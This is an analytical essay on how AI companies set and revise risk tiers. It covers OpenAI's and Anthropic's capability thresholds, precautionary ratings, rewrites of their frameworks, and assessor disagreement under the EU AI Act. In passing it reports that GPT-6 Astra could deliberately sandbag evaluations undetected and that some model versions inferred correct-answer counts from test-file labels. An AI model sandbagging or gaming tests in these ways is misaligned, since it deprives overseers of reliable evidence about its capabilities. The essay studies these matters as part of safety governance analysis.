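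Companies also choose which models to assess in full. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release, but reassesses a later version only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier conclusion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment if a model had improved as much as it would have from a fourfold increase in training compute, or if six months of improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning had accumulated. Both companies compare a new version with the last one they fully assessed, so a series of small updates can't go unassessed indefinitely.

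### Where the scores stop

OpenAI used four tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached High in biology, and adjusted all four scores for refusals.

| Test | Questions | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
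| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 60 | 63.3% | 90% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Three of these thresholds are estimates of the score that only a fifth of human experts would beat. For the unpublished protocols, OpenAI recruited 12 experts, so that threshold depends on the scores of two or three people. The know-how test is also small. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so it would have reached the threshold if it had correctly answered ten of the questions it refused.

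OpenAI's framework has no rule for a model that exceeds three thresholds and misses the fourth. The tests also don't directly measure whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. OpenAI links test scores to that ability by assuming that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things a novice lacks, and that a model that does well on the test questions could make up for it. This hypothesis is plausible, but a higher test score doesn't make it more likely to be true.

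In cybersecurity, the wording of the threshold made the decision difficult. Astra got full marks on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that it remembered some of them from training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Its experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising without offering ideas. Astra broke into both. The browser attack took 29 hours and worked only on a version without some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted it to the official release in another 12 hours. The Critical level requires success against "many" systems, and Astra had broken into two, so OpenAI had to judge whether these successes, together with the benchmark results, meant that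 Astra could do the same to many others.

To assess a model's ability to do AI research, a company can look at its own work. Google may use its own research progress as evidence because others are unlikely to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research. Anthropic has a partly numerical threshold. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power together normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year. At double the speed, they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year. Applying this second test still requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI and how much of the change came from extra staff or chips.

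### Why ruling out gets harder

Showing that a model can do something is usually easier than showing that it can't. One success can be enough to prove the capability, while a failure may only mean that the testers chose the wrong prompt or stopped too soon. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff could keep a model at the second safety level only if they made the case that it was far enough below the next threshold. They had to identify the most likely kinds of misuse, test the model without its safety training, give it the tools a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much it might improve before the next assessment. If they couldn't make the case, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. The policy warned that a model could be treated this way for a long time even if it wasn't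 demonstrably close to the threshold.

A model can move up a tier without any new sign of danger. Suppose, for example, that a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could really help a novice make a weapon. It gives the model a quiz that 98% of dangerous models would pass, but only 20% of harmless ones. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.3%. If it passes, the chance rises to 35%.

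A few generations later, models know so much that 90% of the harmless ones pass as well. The test is now saturated, and a pass leaves the chance of danger at 11%, about where it started. The company can no longer use the test to lower that figure to 0.3%. If it uses the lower tier only when the chance is below 1%, it has to apply the higher one.

A failed test is also less reassuring if a model might fail on purpose. If 20% of dangerous models failed the original quiz instead of 2%, a model that failed would have a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, which is still too high for the lower tier. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. This finding came from adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it is evidence that Astra can do this, but not that it tends to.

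Saturation has already led OpenAI to retire both of its tests for the High level in cybersecurity and to consider retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. OpenAI can still rule out Critical in biology, because Astra scored below the thresholds on all four current tests for that level. But OpenAI describes most of those thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set, and it chose them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It also retired an older Critical test after some versions of the model worked out from a label in the test files how many answers were correct. Astra scored 0% on that test, while its weaker predecessor had scored 7.6%, so a low score there was poor evidence of low capability.

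Google includes this kind of doubt in the definition of one of its levels. A model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness when, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

### The rating decisions of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic applied its rule in May 2025, eight days after that version of the policy took effect, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third-level safeguards, ASL-3. Although it hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training to make weapons, Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

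OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High in biology. It had described in June how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached that level. At the release, it explained that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. More than a year later, OpenAI still calls Astra's High rating in biology a precaution. It has neither confirmed that its models belong at this level nor found a way to show that they don't.

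Anthropic ran into the same problem with AI research. Its 2025 policy let it conclude that a model was below the research thresholds if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. That shortcut doesn't work once models can do such tasks. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 respondents thought that, within three months, better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher.

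These employees knew the work and had used the model, which makes their opinion more relevant than another quiz result. But there were only 16 of them. Even if they were chosen at random, a unanimous result would be compatible with about 17% of all staff disagreeing. They also worked for the company whose product they were rating.

In the Astra case, OpenAI began tightening its controls when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, without waiting for stronger evidence. Within 25 days, it found that the model had reached that level.

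In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds, which covers known kinds of weapons. That November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher one, which covers new kinds. The first decision added little to the company's obligations, because it had already promised to keep its ASL-3 protections. If Mythos 5.2 had crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic would have had to extend protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. A model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and a short test seems unlikely to show whether a model can do this.

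### Are precautionary ratings inflated?

Whether these ratings are tier inflation depends on what the tier means. OpenAI defines High as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and by that definition the rating for ChatGPT agent went beyond the evidence. The rating was accurate if High means that the company can't show the model to be safe without extra protection. Companies have defined their tiers by what a model can do, but they often apply them in this second sense.

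One argument for precaution is that leaving a dangerous model unprotected can do more damage than protecting a harmless one. If it would do 100 times as much, a company should apply the safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%. The model that passed the saturated quiz had an 11% chance of being dangerous, so it would get the safeguards.

Precaution also improves the incentive to test well. A company that moves a model up only when it finds proof of danger can stay in the lower tier by testing half-heartedly. When doubt puts a model in the higher tier, the company has a reason to pay for better tests, because weak ones no longer help it stay in the lower tier. This works only if someone holds the company to a high standard of proof. Otherwise, it can declare that a weak test has ruled out the danger.

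OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction for users at launch than it ultimately wanted. The safeguards can interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and held back one large training run until August 28. The company later had evidence to support the rating that led to these restrictions and delays, but the same safeguards would be just as inconvenient if the model were harmless.

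Precaution can also make a high rating harder to reverse. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests in biology, and Astra refused noticeably more questions than earlier models on some of the tests for High. Because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the safety training raised the adjusted scores and strengthened the case for keeping the model at High. The company attributes most of the large jumps in these scores to refusals rather than greater ability. It could avoid the problem by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as it did for the Critical level.

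If a company rates all its leading models High as a precaution, the label no longer distinguishes them, a problem known in risk matrices as range compression. ChatGPT agent and Astra have the same biology rating, although Astra came out more than a year later. Customers and regulators who want to know which model is more dangerous have to look at the test results.

A precautionary rating is least burdensome when the company already has the required safeguards. Repeating a High rating in biology is therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave if the higher tier were burdensome. The Critical rating for Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI accepted delays and new monitoring costs. But the rating also publicizes how powerful the model is, which may have made the delays and costs easier to accept.

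### Outside checks

Outside organisations have tested some of the claims behind these ratings, although the companies still make the decisions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before its release. According to OpenAI, Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two virology tests, but it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on a third and worse on a fourth (61.6% against 67.6%). These results fit OpenAI's view that Astra's knowledge of biology hadn't improved as much as some of the adjusted scores suggested.

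The security company Irregular found a much clearer improvement in hacking. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating's definition requires success against hardened systems, so this result casts some doubt on it. The result also contrasts with OpenAI's own tests on the browser and the operating system, though part of the difference may come from what each tester counts as hardened.

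The AI Security Institute, a British government body, provided firmer support in December with *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had built a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards turned off, both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while Sol never succeeded. The institute believes this result supports the Critical rating for both Astra models.

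The institute's test also fills a gap in the earlier evidence. OpenAI's work on the browser and the operating system mostly addressed whether Astra could exploit many hardened systems, and Irregular's results leave some doubt that it could. An attack on a whole network is closer to the alternative condition for Critical, which is a novel attack planned from a high-level goal. But the simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

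The institute published its result three months after OpenAI had released Astra, so the result could support the rating but not influence the decision to release it. A failure would also have been much less informative than the success, because it couldn't have shown that Astra was below Critical. A different setup or a longer attempt might still have broken into the network.

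## Have AI companies changed the levels as their models approached them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their levels within months, and sometimes days, of releasing models that the levels were about to affect. Changing a level lets a company avoid a duty without training a weaker model or reporting a false result. It can also be justified, because the companies set many of their levels before any model was close to reaching them.

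### The record of revisions

The table lists the main changes since October 2024 and a model each company released afterwards. Anthropic has the most entries partly because it keeps a detailed change log. A company that recorded fewer of its changes would appear to have made fewer.

| Revision | Looser | Stricter | Later model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication no longer triggers stricter safeguards; full tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI research | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
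| Google, February 2025 | Some safeguards depend on what other companies do | New approach to deceptive models | Gemini 2.0 Pro, a day later |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to design the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion, nuclear weapons and self-replication lose their thresholds; new competitor clause | More detailed requirements for safeguards | o3, a day later |
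| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| Google, September 2025 | None | New level for harmful manipulation | Gemini 3 Pro, two months later |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; protection against state hackers only a recommendation; lower research threshold dropped | New sabotage threshold; regular Risk Reports; public safety roadmap | Claude Mythos Preview, by April |
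| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Research threshold narrowed twice; fewer staff see full Risk Reports | Trust can demand outside reviews; company discloses redactions | Claude Opus 5.5, in September |

Most of the entries in which a company loosened a level have two possible explanations. The company may have learned that it had set the level badly, or keeping to the level may have become burdensome.

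Anthropic's October 2024 revision fits both. It followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had broken some of its own rules. The company had finished its latest tests three days late and, in one area, hadn't designed them to show that its models were at least a sixfold increase in scale away from the next level. The new version doubled the interval between tests and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic said that the old deadlines had led its staff to test often instead of testing well, and that nobody could yet predict a precise margin. These are sensible lessons from experience, but a company that simply found the rules a burden could have given the same reasons.

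The May 2025 change came at a more awkward time, because Anthropic was about to apply its third-level security standard for the first time. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument is reasonable, although an insider who stole the model and published it would also give large numbers of people a copy without safeguards. The argument also doesn't depend on anything discovered that spring, so Anthropic could have excluded these insiders when it rewrote the standard seven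 months earlier.

### OpenAI's two rewrites

OpenAI's original framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In April 2025 the company dropped Low and Medium, saying that they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk one with appropriate safeguards. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could already qualify as Medium. OpenAI now judges the model and its safeguards separately. The public did lose an early warning, because people outside the company can no longer see a model move from Low to Medium.

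Removing persuasion was a bigger change. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the rest through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. But the old upper levels described a model persuasive enough to change the course of a country, and harm on that scale could well be severe.

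Google added its manipulation level five months later, so two companies looking at similar models made opposite decisions. OpenAI returned to the topic in May 2026, when it included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The EU's code of practice names manipulation as a risk that developers must assess, even if they remove it from their voluntary frameworks.

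The cost of safeguards doesn't explain the whole revision. In April, OpenAI could easily have moved the High level in biology to escape the safeguards attached to it, but it kept the level. Three months later, it applied that level to ChatGPT agent without proof that the system had reached it.

In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework, before updating it.

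In August, OpenAI described stricter measures, including stronger isolation for risky computing jobs, wider monitoring, and more evidence of good behaviour before it scales up training. It admitted that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which a model used tools. A rewrite of the framework could add a great deal of monitoring and still weaken its most demanding requirement, which is that OpenAI halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

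OpenAI has continued to accept some delays. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, though OpenAI may have been applying a standard other than the framework's.

### What Anthropic had promised about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop.

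The promise to pause always had an exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version went much further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise as binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

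Version 3.0 removed the promise and divided the policy in two. One part lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do but says it can't commit to alone.

The two lists differ most on models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing it won't make anyone, including teams backed by the most capable states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting models against state-level thieves. Its own plan for the same models is to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, get better at attacking its own safeguards,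 and publish the results. A developer could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument Anthropic recommends.

Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in force. It still promises to maintain its third-level protections, and in April 2026 it added a sentence to clarify that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that's appropriate. This is much weaker than an obligation to pause, because a company always has that freedom.

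### The defence and the criticism

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. RAND says its top standard, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

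Anthropic also cites the ambiguity of its thresholds as a reason for dropping the promise to pause. It had hoped that a model crossing a clear line would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed, which weakened its case. Ambiguity alone is a poor reason to drop the promise, though. In May 2025, Anthropic handled an ambiguous case by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which it could do because they were practical to build. Ambiguity becomes a serious problem when the precaution is a pause of unknown length, so the decisive reasons are that the higher levels are hard to meet and that Anthropic would have to meet them alone.

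Anthropic is fairly open that it considered defining the fourth and fifth safety levels so that they would be easy to meet, and decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Easier definitions would have been a less noticeable form of tier deflation, since the levels would have kept their names but required less.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledges that the biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause. He stresses how much effort the third-level protections took and considers sufficient regulation unlikely. Williams and Freund also report an argument that amounts to Anthropic's own account of the notch problem: declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so the old policy, which was meant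 to reveal danger, gave the company a reason to underrate it.

Critics of the change argue that the promise was useful even if Anthropic was never likely to keep it. Williams and Freund note that breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Keeping it would have required a sacrifice, which would have made it a believable signal that the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the model's release won't have the same effect. They also worry that the eleven other companies with similar frameworks may cite Anthropic when they weaken theirs, without adding anything in return.

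Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive as they studied the new version. In their view, a company that can't meet its own standard alone can pause and fall behind, use the exception and argue that its own models add little risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, since a company that relies on the exception has a reason to play down the risk it adds.

Their list leaves out a narrower promise that Anthropic could have kept without depending on anyone else, which is to pause if it ever failed to maintain its existing protections. Williams and Freund themselves note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause in that case. They also suggest minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval for the most capable models, neither of which would require competitors to cooperate.

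### Rules that depend on competitors

All three companies now link some of their safeguards to what other developers do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

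Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards block 40%. OpenAI could then lower its own figure to anything above 40%, as long as it judged the effect on overall risk to be small. If every company had the same clause, none could use it to go below 40%, but all of them could drop almost to the level of the least careful company. The test of overall risk is also easier to pass when each company is judged separately. If ten companies each add 2% to the existing risk, each can call its own share negligible, even though together they add 20%.

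Google's February 2025 revision described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic's version 3.0 made the same kind of distinction between company commitments and industry recommendations, so it departed more from Anthropic's own earlier policy than from the rest of the industry.

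It did change the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now begins with more modest ones and promises to do more in three situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
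- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises covers a close race against careless competitors, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. The first two also require evidence about other companies' unreleased models and internal safeguards, and Anthropic admits it often won't have enough.

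### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the clearest case of a line that moved as models approached it. The company introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. At the lower level, a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. At the upper level, AI would dramatically speed up progress. The lower level required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining the main risks from a model with goals of its own and how the company had reduced them.

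On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower level, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that level and kept only one, which is close to the old upper level.

Two further revisions narrowed the remaining threshold. Version 3.0 had set it at AI that could "compress" two years of progress into one, and some readers thought this might include AI that doubled researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic ruled that out and required a doubling in the pace of AI progress itself, which is harder to reach because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In July, it decided that AI tools wouldn't meet the threshold if they only kept progress at a constant pace, even if progress would have been half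 as fast without them. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant pace gives no strong reason to expect that.

Each change has a reasonable explanation. Anthropic called the April change a clarification and conceded in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold is flawed if the company can't tell where it lies, and few people would call the replacement of one junior researcher a catastrophe. But a flawed threshold can also be too high, and every correction in 2026 made this one harder to reach.

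Anthropic's handling of the lost duty supports the more charitable explanation. In late 2025 it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the lower level, and it published one for Opus 4.6. If it had removed the level to avoid that work, it is unlikely to have volunteered for it beforehand. But describing these risks is easier than showing that they have been reduced to an acceptable level, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer has to show this.

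The definition of the research threshold now also determines when Anthropic must delay for competitors' sake and when outsiders must review a heavily redacted Risk Report, because both duties apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold. Narrowing the definition postpones all of these duties.

### A dispute over what High requires

A company can also reduce its duties by interpreting its existing framework more narrowly. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) that its framework requires at that level, and that this broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied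 that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

The framework's table of duties supports the Midas Project's reading. For large-scale internal use of a model at High in cybersecurity, the entry is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", with no further condition. Long-range autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could escape the company's controls. This makes OpenAI's account of what it intended believable, but the condition isn't in the entry that sets out the duty. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post published in April 2025, long before the dispute, described cybersecurity as the only category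 that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI's reading is also hard to apply. The company had classified long-range autonomy as a subject for research because its account of the danger wasn't mature, and it set no threshold for it. If the duty depends on autonomy, a model's makers have to decide whether the model is autonomous enough to trigger it, with no threshold to measure against.

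The complaint is only an allegation, and OpenAI's intentions may have been exactly what it says. The dispute still shows why the law could make frameworks vaguer. If a regulator can fine a company for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to promise less or word its promises more loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate documents for their legal duties, which lets them revise their voluntary policies more freely.

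### Learning or cost?

The timing of a change is little evidence of whether a company made it because it had learned more or because it wanted to save money. A company learns most about a threshold when a model comes close to it, which is also when the threshold starts to cost money. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because a company that is honestly learning should find some thresholds too lax and tighten them.

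Anthropic has mostly exchanged firm duties for more openness about what it does. Its rows in the table contain ten looser entries and seven stricter ones. Seven of the looser entries affect thresholds, safeguards or the promise to pause, compared with three of the stricter ones. The changes to testing, disclosure and oversight were more even, with three looser and four stricter.

The count is rough. It weights a promise to pause the same as a note about redactions, and it includes the April clarification, which Anthropic says changed little. It also leaves out changes whose direction is unclear. But the three stricter thresholds don't do much to offset the looser ones. Two of them, for AI research and state weapons programmes, covered abilities that Anthropic's models hadn't reached, so they imposed no immediate burden when the company adopted them, and it later dropped the lower of the research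 levels. The new sabotage threshold mainly requires Anthropic to report on its models and its monitoring.

Cost also explains which duties survived. Anthropic kept the third-level protections, which it had already paid to build, and dropped promises whose cost was unknown and might have been enormous. But it announced the most important change openly, gave reasons that critics could examine, and added duties that a company interested only in saving money would have avoided. The record fits a company that learned its levels were badly defined and became much more willing to change them once they might force it to stop.

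Better evidence would come from rating the same model under both the old and the new wording, since the results could differ. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons depended on whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Since the revision of May 2026, it has depended on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. A model that speeds up a state's existing specialists but can't replace one might cross only the old threshold. A model that could replace a specialist, but adds little for a state that already employs several, might cross only the new one. Anthropic used the new wording when it judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. The revision changed that rating only if the model would have crossed the old threshold, in which case it spared Anthropic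 a stricter set of duties within six months.

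## Do different assessors put the same system in the same tier?

A model's rating can depend on how a company words its threshold, as with Anthropic's two definitions of a novel weapon, and on who reads the wording. In the best available experiment on the EU AI Act, people with nothing to gain from the answer put the same system in different classes. Security professionals still disagree about the severity of software flaws after years of using one scale. Honest disagreement also makes boundary gaming harder to spot, because it is difficult to fault a provider for picking the class with fewer obligations if half of the experts would have picked it too.

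### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater reliability is the share of cases on which two assessors agree, but it can be misleading when one tier is very common. If two assessors each picked 5% of systems at random and called them high-risk, they would still agree on about 90% of systems.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

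Observed disagreement is how often two ratings of the same case differ. Expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two assessors each rate ten systems. Both call one system high-risk, both call seven not high-risk, and they split over the other two, so observed disagreement is 0.2. Of their 20 ratings, 4 are "high-risk" and 16 are not. The probability that two of these ratings drawn at random differ is 2 × 4 × 16 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.337. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.337, or 0.41.

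Now suppose they both call four systems high-risk and four not, and again split over two. They still agree on 80% of systems, but the pool now contains ten ratings of each kind, so expected disagreement rises to 0.526 and alpha is 0.62. The same 80% is stronger evidence of reliability here because less agreement would be expected by chance.

### Disagreement near the line

Assessors can be equally careful with every case and still disagree mostly about the ones near a threshold. Suppose each assessor estimates a model's capability with a normally distributed error and puts the model in the higher tier if the estimate is above the threshold. The table gives the model's true distance above the threshold in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical size of an error.

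| Distance above the line | Chance that one assessor picks the higher tier | Chance that two assessors agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% |

The last column adds the chance that both pick the higher tier to the chance that both pick the lower one. At one standard deviation, this is 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. The figures are the same for models below the line.

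The average rate of agreement depends heavily on which cases the assessors get. If 90 of 100 models are two standard deviations from the threshold and 10 are right on it, two assessors agree 91% of the time. When developers respond by bunching their models at the threshold, the tier scheme becomes less reliable as well as less protective. If they move 40 of the clear cases there, agreement falls to 73%, although the assessors are as good as before.

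Better measurement shrinks the range of scores over which assessors are likely to disagree. Averaging four independent estimates halves the standard deviation of the error, so a model that was one standard deviation from the line between tiers is now two away. Two panels of four assessors would put that model in the same tier 96% of the time, compared with 73% for two single assessors. A model exactly on the line is still equally likely to be put in either tier, however good the tests are.

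All this assumes that the assessors draw the line between tiers in the same place. If they read the wording differently, better measurement can make them agree less often. Suppose one assessor's line is higher than the other's by one standard deviation of their measurement error, and a model lies halfway between the two lines. The assessors agree about it 43% of the time. If both halve their error, they agree only 27% of the time, because each more consistently reaches a different answer. A better definition of the line can settle that kind of dispute, which more testing can't do.

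### Sixteen people and eight AI systems

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, Hanif (2023) tested how consistently people apply a draft of the AI Act. All 16 participants worked in AI-related fields, and seven had a legal background. The participants sorted short descriptions of AI systems into four classes: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk (the class with transparency duties) and minimal-risk.

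Four of the eight systems were obvious cases, which the draft covered. The other four were non-obvious cases that earlier writers had described as complicated. Each participant classified four systems using only the relevant articles of the draft, then the other four using a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a class. Hanif rotated the systems so that eight participants rated each one from the articles and the other eight rated it with the tree.

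| Krippendorff's alpha | Obvious, articles only | Obvious, with tree | Non-obvious, articles only | Non-obvious, with tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal background (7) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Other backgrounds (9) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| All participants (16) | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

With the tree, agreement rose on the obvious cases and fell on the non-obvious ones. Hanif describes values between 0.41 and 0.60 as moderate agreement, but Krippendorff's own standard is stricter. A journal article on the same experiment, *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024), states that by that standard, values above 0.8 are satisfactory and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. No figure in the table reaches 0.67, even for lawyers rating examples from the law.

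The thesis also compares the answers on the obvious cases with the correct classes. Its percentages correspond to these counts:

| System | Correct class | Right answers, articles only | Right answers, with tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filter | Minimal-risk | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Chatbot | Limited-risk | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Emotion recognition for patients | High-risk | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
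| Remote biometric identification of protesters | Prohibited | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, or two more correct answers out of 32. Correct answers rose by three for the chatbot and fell by one across the other three cases. Using only the articles, three of eight people put a spam filter, the standard example of a harmless system, in the wrong class. The tree didn't help with the high-risk system, even though a mistake about a lawful product has the most serious consequences in that class.

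### How a clearer procedure can divide people

Ratings changed most for a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to help with their treatment. Using the articles alone, most participants rated it high-risk. Transparency duties seemed too weak because the children were vulnerable, but a ban seemed too strict for a robot that was there to help them. With the tree, most participants rated it either prohibited or limited-risk, the classes on either side of high-risk.

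The split began at the tree's first question, whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values. Participants who answered yes moved on to the banned practices, which include exploiting vulnerable groups, and many concluded that the robot did one of these. Those who answered no skipped the questions about high-risk uses and classed the robot as limited-risk because it interacts with people. Two people who disagreed only slightly about how harmful the robot was could therefore place it two classes apart.

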